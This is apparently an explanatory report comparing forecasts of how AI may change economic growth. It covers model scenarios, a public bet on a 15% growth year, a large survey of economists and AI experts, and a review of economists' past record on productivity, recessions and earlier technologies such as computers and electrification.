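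The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI and benefits when people expect AI to be transformative. Jones, one of its co-authors, became an Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026. The company had approached him after he finished his paper on weak links. One input, the share of tasks that AI affects today, comes from records of how people use Anthropic's own model. These interests are a reason to check the inputs, which is easy because the paper lists every value and equation. The online version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, also lets readers enter their own values. The choice of scenarios is harder to check, and readers who see three columns may mistake the middle one for a forecast.

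Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are rising. GDP will not help much that soon, because it barely differs between the scenarios before 2028, but the share of work done with AI differs earlier. Korinek and colleagues put that share at 1.4% in mid-2026, and their equations imply that by mid-2027 it will reach 1.9% in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. Shares this small are hard to measure with surveys of firms, but in the extreme scenario the share would triple within a year, and a change that large should be visible.

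### The argument for 4–5% growth

Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and point out that even an undergraduate textbook model produces it with innocent-looking numbers. But for practical reasons they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10–15 years. Their baseline is 4–5%, which they decline to call a forecast. It is close to Anthropic's substantial scenario and far above Acemoglu's estimate. The disagreement is not simply between AI companies and outside economists, since Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026).

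Moll and Imas list five assumptions and argue that double-digit growth needs all of them:

- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

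Requiring all five is too strict. Korinek and colleagues reach 15% growth in 2030 with almost no contribution from research, and the one-year doubling in *The AI Industrial Explosion* involves no new technology. Explosive research may be necessary to keep growth in double digits for decades, but a few very fast years could come from automation alone.

The assumptions about automation and spending matter most, and the bottleneck calculation can test them together. Suppose that within fifteen years AI makes everything it can do practically free, while the rest of the economy still needs people and does not improve. With an elasticity of 0.5, the size of that remainder sets a ceiling on output:

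| Share of the economy that still needs people | Ceiling if workers stay | Annual growth over 15 years | Ceiling if workers move | Annual growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 38% (all non-cognitive work) | 2.7 times | 6.7% | 7.1 times | 13.9% |
| 10% | 10 times | 16.6% | 100 times | 35.9% |

If half the economy still needs people and they cannot change jobs, growth is 4.7%, almost exactly the Moll–Imas baseline. If only a tenth does, growth easily reaches double digits. The calculation is crude, since it ignores the time needed to build machines and treats all spending as payment for labour. Still, it shows that someone who accepts a forecast of 4–5% growth must think either that a large part of the economy will still depend on people in 2041 or that firms will be slow to use what AI can do.

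There are good reasons both to expect rapid growth and to doubt it. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* concludes that automating remote work would probably not cause explosive growth by itself, because most jobs involve some physical work. Firms also took decades to reorganise around earlier technologies. But Korinek and colleagues note that even in the extreme scenario, people adopt AI more slowly than they recently took up the leading language models. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the incentive to deploy AI grows with the value of the labour it replaces.

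Moll and Imas expect some spending to stay with human providers even when machines could do the work. They mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which customers value partly because a person provides them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who raise this objection may not have considered how good the AI versions could be. Neither side has measured what share of total spending would remain with human providers. Measuring it would be useful, because knowing whether it is closer to a tenth or a half would settle most of the disagreement.

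The assumption about buyers concerns an old worry that automation removes its own customers, because the people who lose their jobs also buy the products. Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's version of this argument in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and, according to Fortune (2026), thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink. Investment is also spending, so an economy can grow quickly while consumers buy little if business owners put their profits into more data centres and factories. The owners would need to expect demand for the eventual output, however, and Korinek and colleagues leave out any fall in demand caused by unemployment. Their extreme scenario is probably too optimistic about demand, since income from cognitive work falls by 31%.

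Cyberattacks are different because they would mostly interrupt growth. An attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would turn a year of 15% growth into one of about 9%, and the economy could recover afterwards. The lasting damage would come from firms becoming afraid to connect AI to important systems.

The evidence on research supports Moll and Imas for the next few years but is unclear after that. Korinek and colleagues find a tiny effect by 2030, partly because laboratories still need physical work. They call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out the feedback from research to automation. Korinek also wrote a 2026 paper with Davidson and two others on when automating AI research would produce explosive growth, and Ruan describes the conditions they found as demanding.

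### A bet on 15% growth

MacAskill's side and Moll's side have bet on whether US output per person will rise by 15% within a year before 2034. The bet gives them a specific question that can be settled, whereas almost any outcome is consistent with claims like "AI will transform the economy" and "growth will take longer than insiders think".

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), published on 9 November, reports the bet's stakes as $80,000 against $20,000 and includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson among the participants. The original terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed on 15–16 August, mention neither man and describe three separate bets. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The November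 figures may describe a later bet or be a mistake. The odds are four to one in both versions, so the break-even probability is still 20%.

Several of the less prominent terms make the odds easier to interpret. The parties adjust the payments for inflation, so nobody gains or loses from a change in the value of the dollar. They keep their money until the bet ends, so the odds don't need to compensate them for seven years of lost investment returns. If the government stops publishing the data, a neutral arbiter decides the outcome. The weakness is that the winners have to trust the losers to pay.

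The bet's threshold matters as much as its wording. Korinek and colleagues report growth as a change in logarithms, so their 15.4% is an ordinary growth rate of 16.6%. Under the extreme scenario, per-person growth would therefore be high enough for MacAskill to win the bet early in 2030. Growth of 12% every year from 2027 to 2033 would more than double US output and refute Moll and Imas's argument, but Moll would still win the bet. He would also win if growth stayed at 2%, which is well below his own baseline.

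A 15% year would also be stronger evidence about which forecasters to trust than the absence of one. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible, but one gives the 15% year a probability of 30% and the other gives it 2%. If it happens, the first forecaster's view becomes 15 times as credible as the second's (30 ÷ 2). If it does not, the second's view becomes only 1.4 times as credible as the first's (98 ÷ 70), because both thought it probably would not happen.

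Several forecasting questions would test the competing views better than one. Forecasters could give separate probabilities that annual growth will reach at least 5%, 10% and 15% in at least one year before 2034. They could also estimate the probability that US output per person will have doubled by 2041, which is roughly what the Moll–Imas baseline implies. A forecast of the share of work done with AI in 2027 could be checked within a year.

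Growth questions don't suit someone who expects AI to change everything but can't say whether for better or worse. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, holds roughly that view. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a different kind of bet that the economist Bryan Caplan negotiated with him, which runs to the end of 2044 and covers both dramatically good and dramatically bad outcomes. By contrast, Moll would win the MacAskill bet if AI wrecked the economy.

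## Asking economists and comparing their answers with other groups

Growth models rarely show how many economists believe the assumptions behind them. To find out, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

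Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030. They also forecast growth, employment and inequality, first taking everything into account and then assuming a particular scenario had come true.

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Nearly all freelance jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
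| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people do | Help in any home or factory in the world |

A capability counts only if AI can match a person's cost and reliability. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and according to the instructions, regulation or slow integration might delay its use. The rapid scenario is roughly AGI plus capable robots.

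In the next table, the probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians for annual growth in US GDP.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
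| Growth 2025–29 if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth 2045–49 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

AI experts consider rapid AI progress only slightly more likely than economists do. The two groups disagree more about how fast the economy would grow if it happened. For 2045–49, the AI experts' median forecast is 5.3% a year and the economists' is 3.5%. Over twenty years, an economy would grow to 2.8 times its original size at the higher rate and double at the lower one. Even 5.3% is far below the 15% that MacAskill's side has bet on.

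### Official forecasts

The economists' median forecast of 2.5% is higher than most of the forecasts Karger and colleagues compared it with. For 2025–29, they found nine from government agencies, international organisations and private firms. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the Office of Management and Budget in the president's executive office, is 2.8%. Only two of the nine extend to 2045–49. At 1.3% and 1.6%, they are about a percentage point below the economists' median.

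AI explains only part of that difference. Even if AI progress is slow, the economists expect growth of 2.0% in 2045–49, which is above both official projections.

The median economist expects TFP to grow by 1.2% a year in 2025–29, up from a recent 0.97%. Compared with the task-based estimates, that rise of about 0.2 percentage points is roughly three times what Acemoglu expects from AI and close to the bottom of the OECD's first range. The rise also includes any changes unrelated to AI.

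### Why rapid progress adds so little

In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to produce measurable gains. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The survey also covered adoption. In 2024, people used generative AI in about 3.4% of US working hours. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects this share to reach 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The typical economist therefore thinks that in 2030, people would still do three quarters of their work without AI, even though it could outperform every freelance programmer and paralegal. The bottleneck calculations in the previous section depended on how much work AI cannot do. Little such work remains in the rapid scenario, so a forecast of 3.5% growth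 has to depend mainly on firms being slow to use AI.

The economists expect larger changes in employment. At the start of 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. The median forecast for 2050 is 59.2% if AI progress is slow, with most of the fall due to ageing, and 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. In an adult population of 270 million, that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. The economists expect unemployment of only 6% if progress is rapid, so they think most of these people would stop looking for work. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share that Karger and colleagues say was last seen in 1939.

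### Disagreement about arrival and about effects

Economists disagree a good deal about what AI will be able to do. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But these differences hardly affect their growth forecasts. Weighting the economists' medians for 2025–29 by their average probabilities gives:

(0.14 × 3.3%) + (0.47 × 2.6%) + (0.39 × 2.0%) = 2.5%

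If the chance of rapid progress were 50%, with the other two chances reduced in proportion, the result would be only 2.8%.

Karger and colleagues examined this more formally by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, disagree either about how likely rapid progress is or about what growth will be. For now, we can ignore each forecaster's uncertainty about their own forecast.

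| What they disagree about | Chance of rapid progress (A, B) | Growth if rapid (A, B) | Growth otherwise (A, B) | Overall forecast (A, B) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 30%, 10% | 3.3%, 3.3% | 2.3%, 2.3% | 2.6%, 2.4% | 0.01 |
| Effects | 20%, 20% | 3.8%, 2.8% | 2.8%, 1.8% | 3.0%, 2.0% | 0.25 |
| Arrival, when rapid progress adds 10 points | 30%, 10% | 12.3%, 12.3% | 2.3%, 2.3% | 5.3%, 3.3% | 1.00 |

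In the first row, A thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as B does, yet their growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. In the second row, they agree about AI's capabilities, but their growth forecasts differ by 1 point.

The real calculation also includes each economist's own uncertainty, which is the largest part. For this calculation, Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid one.

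| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2045–49 | Labour force participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

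For growth in 2025–29, disagreement about effects is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about arrival. Disagreement about arrival is so small because these economists think, on average, that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, as in the first row of the example. If they thought it would add ten points and nothing else changed, disagreement about arrival would be a hundred times as large as it is now, and larger than disagreement about effects.

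Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about capabilities as disagreement about "effects". Economists differ most about how likely the slow scenario is, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17% and 60%. But growth differs by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so correcting for this would shift roughly 1% of the total variance.

### Cunningham's opposite view

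Cunningham had compared published forecasts and concluded the reverse. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters disagreed mainly about how fast AI's capabilities would improve, and much less about how quickly firms would adopt it or how well it could replace human work.

The forecasts Cunningham collected support this. A 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh gives growth of about 18% a year, roughly ten times the ordinary rate, if AI can do every task within twenty years. If that takes only five years, output doubles every four years. At the other end of Cunningham's table, a team at the International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's method and most of his inputs, and found that AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year in Europe. Most of the difference between these results comes from how much work the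 economists assume AI will do. Cunningham's 2025 conference notes, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, accordingly list a need for better theories and measures of AI capabilities as well as more economic forecasts.

The two findings are compatible because they describe different sets of forecasts. Cunningham compared models ranging from current AI tools to full automation, and capability greatly affects the forecasts across that range. The survey compared individuals, most of whom think that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly. The economists and AI experts surveyed gave rapid progress nearly the same probability, but their forecasts for 2045–49 under that scenario differ by 1.8 points.

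When Karger and colleagues told economists to assume AI that beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the economists' median growth forecast for 2045–49 rose only from 2.5% to 3.5%. This undermines the common explanation that economists' forecasts are low because they haven't considered how capable AI might become. To forecast explosive growth, economists would also have to believe that AI will be adopted quickly and that bottlenecks won't hold growth back much.

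But beliefs about capability and adoption are hard to separate over long periods, as one of the survey's superforecasters argues in Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The usual evidence on adoption comes from existing firms learning to use a new tool, but sufficiently capable AI could run new firms that replace the old ones. So a person who expects fast adoption in the 2040s may be picturing better AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also have pictured different capabilities under the same scenario. They think the effect was small, because the respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics.

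### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take the survey, and 147 (3%) completed it. A later check of qualifications reduced that number to 121. Those invited included every Nobel laureate in economics, the Clark Center's panel of prominent US economists and 200 of the most cited authors at American institutions, but only two of these well-known economists are in the final sample. The economists who responded were younger than those invited, had published less in leading journals and were more often based in Europe.

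To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to economists from under-represented regions and levels of experience, which barely changed the results. But weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Economists who study AI made up 22% of those invited and 35% of those who took part, so interest in the subject probably affected who replied. Bayesian Investor suspects the opposite problem among AI company staff, since those who expect AI to change everything soon may have been too busy building it to spend eight hours on the survey. This is speculation, but it cannot be ruled out when only 30 of the roughly 2,200 staff on the invitation list completed the survey.

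The small sample also makes the difference between economists and AI experts less certain. The AI experts' median of 5.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 7.0%, which overlaps with the economists' interval of 3.0% to 4.0%.

### What the medians and dates leave out

The AI experts' median best guess for annual growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress was 5.3%, but a quarter of them guessed 10% or more. Bayesian Investor forecast even faster growth, 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, in a similar survey in February 2026.

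A single forecast can also include both very good and very bad outcomes. One economist entered growth of −100% as the 10th percentile for 2050, to represent a catastrophe, and 20% as the best case, which they described as "material utopia for all". A finance ministry may reasonably plan around the median, but an insurer or a defence ministry needs to know about forecasts like these.

The dates in the questions cause a less obvious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the five years up to the *start* of 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, most of those years would pass before AI reached the described capabilities, and the first year was nearly over when the survey began. The second growth question covers 2045–49, so a boom between 2030 and 2044 would fall outside both periods. One economist explained that growth in the later period would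 be much lower if firms had finished adopting AI by then. The survey's low medians are therefore weak evidence against a burst of very fast growth in the 2030s, which is when Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to replace most human labour.

The questionnaire may also have influenced the answers. It displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates. It also included the average probabilities that an earlier panel of experts had given the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios (30%, 48% and 22%). The surveyed economists then gave the moderate scenario 47%.

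### The scenarios compared with AI in December 2026

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticizes another survey that uses the same scenarios. It argues that even the slow scenario assumes extremely fast progress, and describes that scenario as AGI or close to it. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, and seeing three ambitious scenarios may have made the middle one seem moderate.

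In software, the slow scenario now looks modest. In that scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can handle about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But progress in software is little evidence of progress in robotics, and all three scenarios include robots.

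An economist answering today would have good reason to give slow progress a probability below 39%. But by the weighted average above, moving all 39% to the moderate scenario would raise expected growth in 2025–29 only from 2.5% to 2.7%. Economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their growth forecasts were similar.

### Polls of prominent economists

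The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls the kind of senior economists who mostly declined to take part in the larger survey. It has asked them whether AI will substantially increase growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. These answers fit the larger survey's results but are much less informative, because two economists can both agree that AI will "substantially" increase growth even if one expects an extra 0.3 percentage points a year and the other expects 3.

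A poll in early 2026 asked economists for numerical forecasts, but only for the next two years. Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, had argued that an AI productivity boom would allow lower interest rates. The Financial Times' *Economists reject Kevin Warsh’s claim that AI boom will enable rate cuts* (2026) reported that economists in its joint survey with Chicago's Booth business school were sceptical. According to an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, most of the 45 respondents expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral interest rate (the rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down) each by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years. Because the forecasts cover such a short period, they are compatible with expecting transformative AI in the 2030s.

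All these surveys measure what people believe, and a widely held belief can be wrong. The four groups in the survey by Karger and colleagues all forecast growth of about 2.5% for 2025–29, but they had seen the same historical charts, so their answers are not independent. The researchers plan to compare the forecasts with what happens. In 2027 they can check the forecasts for GDP growth over 2026 and for the leading AI company's revenue at the end of that year, but they will have to wait until 2050 to check the forecasts on which the groups differ most.

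## Checking economists' record on earlier technologies

Economists forecast growth throughout the spread of computers and the internet, and enough time has passed to judge those forecasts. Neither technology was transformative in the sense used here, so economists' record on them is only indirect evidence about AI, but it does show which mistakes they tend to make when a technology changes the growth rate.

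### Scoring a forecast from 1997

Checking economists' record requires forecasts written at the time, because later retellings are often inaccurate. Early each year, the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* collects economists' forecasts of average annual growth in US labour productivity over that year and the next nine. According to Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, the median forecast stayed at 1.5% from 1992 through 1998. Actual growth over the ten-year periods was 2.1–2.7% a year, depending on the starting year, so the forecasts were 0.6–1.2 percentage points too low.

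The productivity data available in 1997 looked much worse than today's data for the same years. In February 1997, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that productivity had grown by only 0.7% a year over the previous decade. Its first estimate for 1996 alone was 0.8%, which later revisions raised to 2.7%, partly because statisticians began to count software as investment. Large revisions still happen. In November 2026, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. A month later, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised that figure to 2.4%, after revising the third quarter's annualised growth rate from 3.6% to 4.9%.

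A fair no-change rule must therefore use the figures available to forecasters at the time. The table compares that rule with the survey and the ten-year projection from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

| Forecast made in 1997 | Annual growth | Error if growth was 2.1% | Error if growth was 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the previous decade, as published then | 0.7% | −1.4 | −2.0 |
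| CBO | 1.15% | −0.95 | −1.55 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.5% | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The professional forecasters beat the rule by 0.8 points. They would have done no better than a rule built from revised data, because CBO (2023) now puts average productivity growth from 1974 to 1996 at about 1.5%, the same as the survey's forecast.

We also need to separate errors about technology from other errors. Output growth is roughly growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, for example, BLS reports output growth of 2.7% a year, with 2.3% from productivity and 0.4% from hours. Hours depend largely on the size of the labour force, which the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Term Economic Growth and Budget Projections* describes as fairly straightforward to estimate. The blog post *Hubris in Scorekeeping* reports that CBO expected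 GDP to grow by 2.0% a year from 2018 to 2024, and that it grew by 2.5% despite the pandemic. We can't tell whether CBO misjudged technology without knowing how much of that half-point difference came from productivity and how much from hours.

The 1997 forecasts were about productivity, so errors in predicting population don't affect them. They were too low despite the 2001 recession. CBO attributes the acceleration in productivity to faster technological progress, especially in information technology, and to heavy investment in the new equipment, so the forecasting error was mostly about technology.

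### Changes in the productivity trend

Since the 1940s, the US productivity trend has changed three times, and forecasters missed the change each time.

| Period | Average productivity growth | What forecasters did |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.8% | |
| 1974–96 | about 1.5% | Expected the earlier, faster growth to continue |
| 1997–2005 | more than 3% | Underestimated growth for several years |
| 2006–22 | 1.4% | Had just raised their forecasts |

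In the 1970s, forecasters kept assuming that productivity would grow as it had in the previous two decades (CBO 2002). In 2004, just as the computer boom was ending, the professional forecasters raised their ten-year forecast of annual productivity growth to 2.5%, but productivity grew by 1.3% a year. They had cut the forecast to 1.3% by February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and raised it to 1.8% by early 2026. Syverson (2026) calculates that productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022.

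Economists were thus too optimistic about productivity twice and too pessimistic once. Extrapolation from recent trends explains this better than a general scepticism about technology. The Congressional Research Service says productivity projections are often just those trends, adjusted for the forecaster's optimism or pessimism.

Extrapolation is sensible most of the time. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* tested how well past productivity growth predicts growth over the next five years. For the nonfarm business sector, projecting the latest year forward gave an average error of 1.25 points, compared with 0.86 for the average of the last five years and 0.76 for the average of the last forty. However, the forty-year average is also the slowest of the three to reflect the start of a new period of growth.

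Even the smallest of these errors is about ten times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expects AI to add, and more than seven times the 0.1 points that CBO has added to its projection. Five years of productivity data could not show whether either figure was right. Errors of ordinary size still matter to governments. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites a CBO estimate that productivity growth half a point above the baseline would leave US federal debt about 40% lower relative to GDP by 2052.

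CBO's record on GDP looks better than its record on productivity trends. Its five-year forecasts from 1979 to 2018 were too high by 0.2 points on average, and the typical miss in either direction was 0.8 points. The Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts, was about as accurate, and the president's economists were slightly less so. But averages like these don't show the turning points, because forecasts that were too high in the 1970s and too low in the 1990s partly cancel out. Most of the causes of error that CBO lists, such as recessions, oil prices and the pandemic, have little to do with technology.

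CBO uses its past errors to estimate the uncertainty of its forecasts. In 2023 it expected growth of 1.9% a year over five years, with about a two-thirds chance that growth would fall between 0.6% and 3.1%. This method assumes that the next forty years will bring the same kinds of surprises as the last forty, so the range cannot help in judging the probability of 15% growth.

Some economists discuss outcomes that their central forecasts leave out. Fernald (2016), writing about a "new normal" for US growth, named another burst of productivity from information technology, like that of 1995–2004, as an upside risk. Economists get no credit for such a warning if only their central forecasts are scored. It would be hard to give Fernald much credit anyway, because the passage that named the burst did not say how likely it was.

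### Recessions and booms

The best-known evidence against economic forecasters is their record on recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries, which had 153 recessions between 1992 and 2014. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast was for output to fall in only 5 of the 153 cases. By October of the recession year, it was for a fall in 118 cases and growth in the other 35. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical.

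This is poor evidence about how well economists forecast the effects of technology, since recessions usually come from financial crises, wars or changes in policy. It is also a harsher test than it seems, because economies were in recession in about 12% of the years studied. A forecaster who always names the most likely outcome will almost never predict a recession, even if they are well aware of the risk. The size of the errors is harder to excuse, since growth forecasts made in April of the recession year were still too high by 2 percentage points on average.

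An and colleagues also looked at booms, which bear more directly on AI. They counted a year as a boom if growth exceeded the country's average by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how much growth normally varies. In December of a boom year, forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues suggest that economic models may be unable to generate big departures from a steady rate of growth. If so, forecasters who rely on such models would probably underestimate an AI boom for some time after it started. However, the evidence covers only forecasts one or two years ahead, and many of the booms were in emerging economies, where growth can jump for reasons unrelated to new technology.

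### Famous predictions

Arguments about economists and technology often rely on a handful of quotations that people remember because they were very wrong or well phrased. People rarely repeat ordinary errors, such as a forecast of 1.5% when the actual figure was 2.1%, so these quotations can't show how often economists are wrong. The popular versions also tend to differ from the originals.

John Maynard Keynes predicted in a 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, which implies growth of 1.4–2.1% a year. Output per person has since risen roughly sevenfold in the United States and fivefold in Britain, so with a few years left the forecast looks very good. It has held up even though Keynes assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population,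 and there were both. He is better known for the fifteen-hour week, which he suggested as a way of sharing out whatever work was left, but most full-time employees still work more than twice that. Keynes was better at predicting how much people would be able to produce than what they would do with it, which may be harder to predict for AI too.

In a 1987 book review, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was describing the statistics of the day, not making a forecast, so the pickup in productivity growth about ten years later doesn't make his observation wrong.

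In a 1998 article for the magazine *Red Herring*, Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically and that by about 2005 its economic effect would be no greater than the fax machine's. The first prediction was badly wrong, as the number of internet users grew from under 200 million to about a billion in those seven years. The second is probably wrong too, but there is no agreed way to measure the fax machine's economic effect. Krugman later described the line as a playful contribution to an anniversary issue of the *New York Times Magazine*, but he seems to have been thinking of a different article.

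In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk from computers. They wrote that these occupations were "potentially automatable", perhaps within a decade or two, and declined to estimate how many jobs would actually go. Newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. US payrolls grew by about 20 million over the next ten years, which refutes that forecast but doesn't refute Frey and Osborne's claim, because they were estimating what computers could do and gave only a very loose date. In 2016 a team writing for the OECD looked at the tasks within each job instead of whole occupations and put the share at 9%. Such a large difference between the two estimates is another reason to treat exposure figures carefully.

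Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, perhaps the best-known pessimist about modern technology, appears to have overestimated productivity growth. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), he predicted that productivity in the private business sector outside farming would grow by 2.05% a year from 2007 to 2027. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it grew by 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and has grown by 2.3% a year since then, or about 1.8% a year overall. Productivity would have to grow by about 6% a year from now on to match Gordon's forecast by the end of 2027.

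### Gordon's bet with Brynjolfsson

Gordon later became more pessimistic, and his timing was very poor. By 2021 he had bet Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that US productivity growth would average no more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025) that the bet is more about reputation.

*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by a co-founder of Brynjolfsson's company Workhelix, gives both sides' reasoning. Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. (Syverson now puts the figure at about 1.5%, which would make 1.8% a less demanding target.) Brynjolfsson argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that affects almost every industry and speeds up discovery. According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021),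 Gordon saw the slow growth of recent decades as a sign that long-term growth might be ending, though he allowed that the pandemic would help slightly by pushing firms to digitise.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity grew by 2.3% a year over the first six and three quarter years, so he wins if it grows by an average of 0.8% a year until the end of 2029. If the professional forecasters' 1.8% is a reasonable guess for the remaining years, Gordon wins only if growth falls a full percentage point short of that. Judging by the errors that the Economic Policy Institute found, that happens about one time in five, or slightly more often over a period as short as three years. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* shows a 66% chance of Brynjolfsson winning, but only 14 people had contributed.

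It is much less clear that he would win for the reason he gave. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the pickup probably has older causes. Syverson notes that it started when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy, just after the pandemic had led more people to switch jobs and start businesses. Daniel Rock, a co-author of Brynjolfsson's, thinks the pickup reflects the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI's effects have yet to appear in the statistics.

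One way to test these explanations is to check whether productivity accelerated most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson found that it did, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because its productivity rose quickly with little use of AI. Without retail the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice".

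### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson's side of the bet rests on a theory about why new technologies take so long to raise productivity. Its main historical example comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared the electric motor with the computer. Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then rose rapidly in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

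The delay came mostly from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts connected by belts to every machine. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the shafts, the belts and the multi-storey building, and saved little. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings that were cheaper to build and easier to change. Demolishing a working factory to do this rarely made sense, so the new layout spread as old factories wore out.

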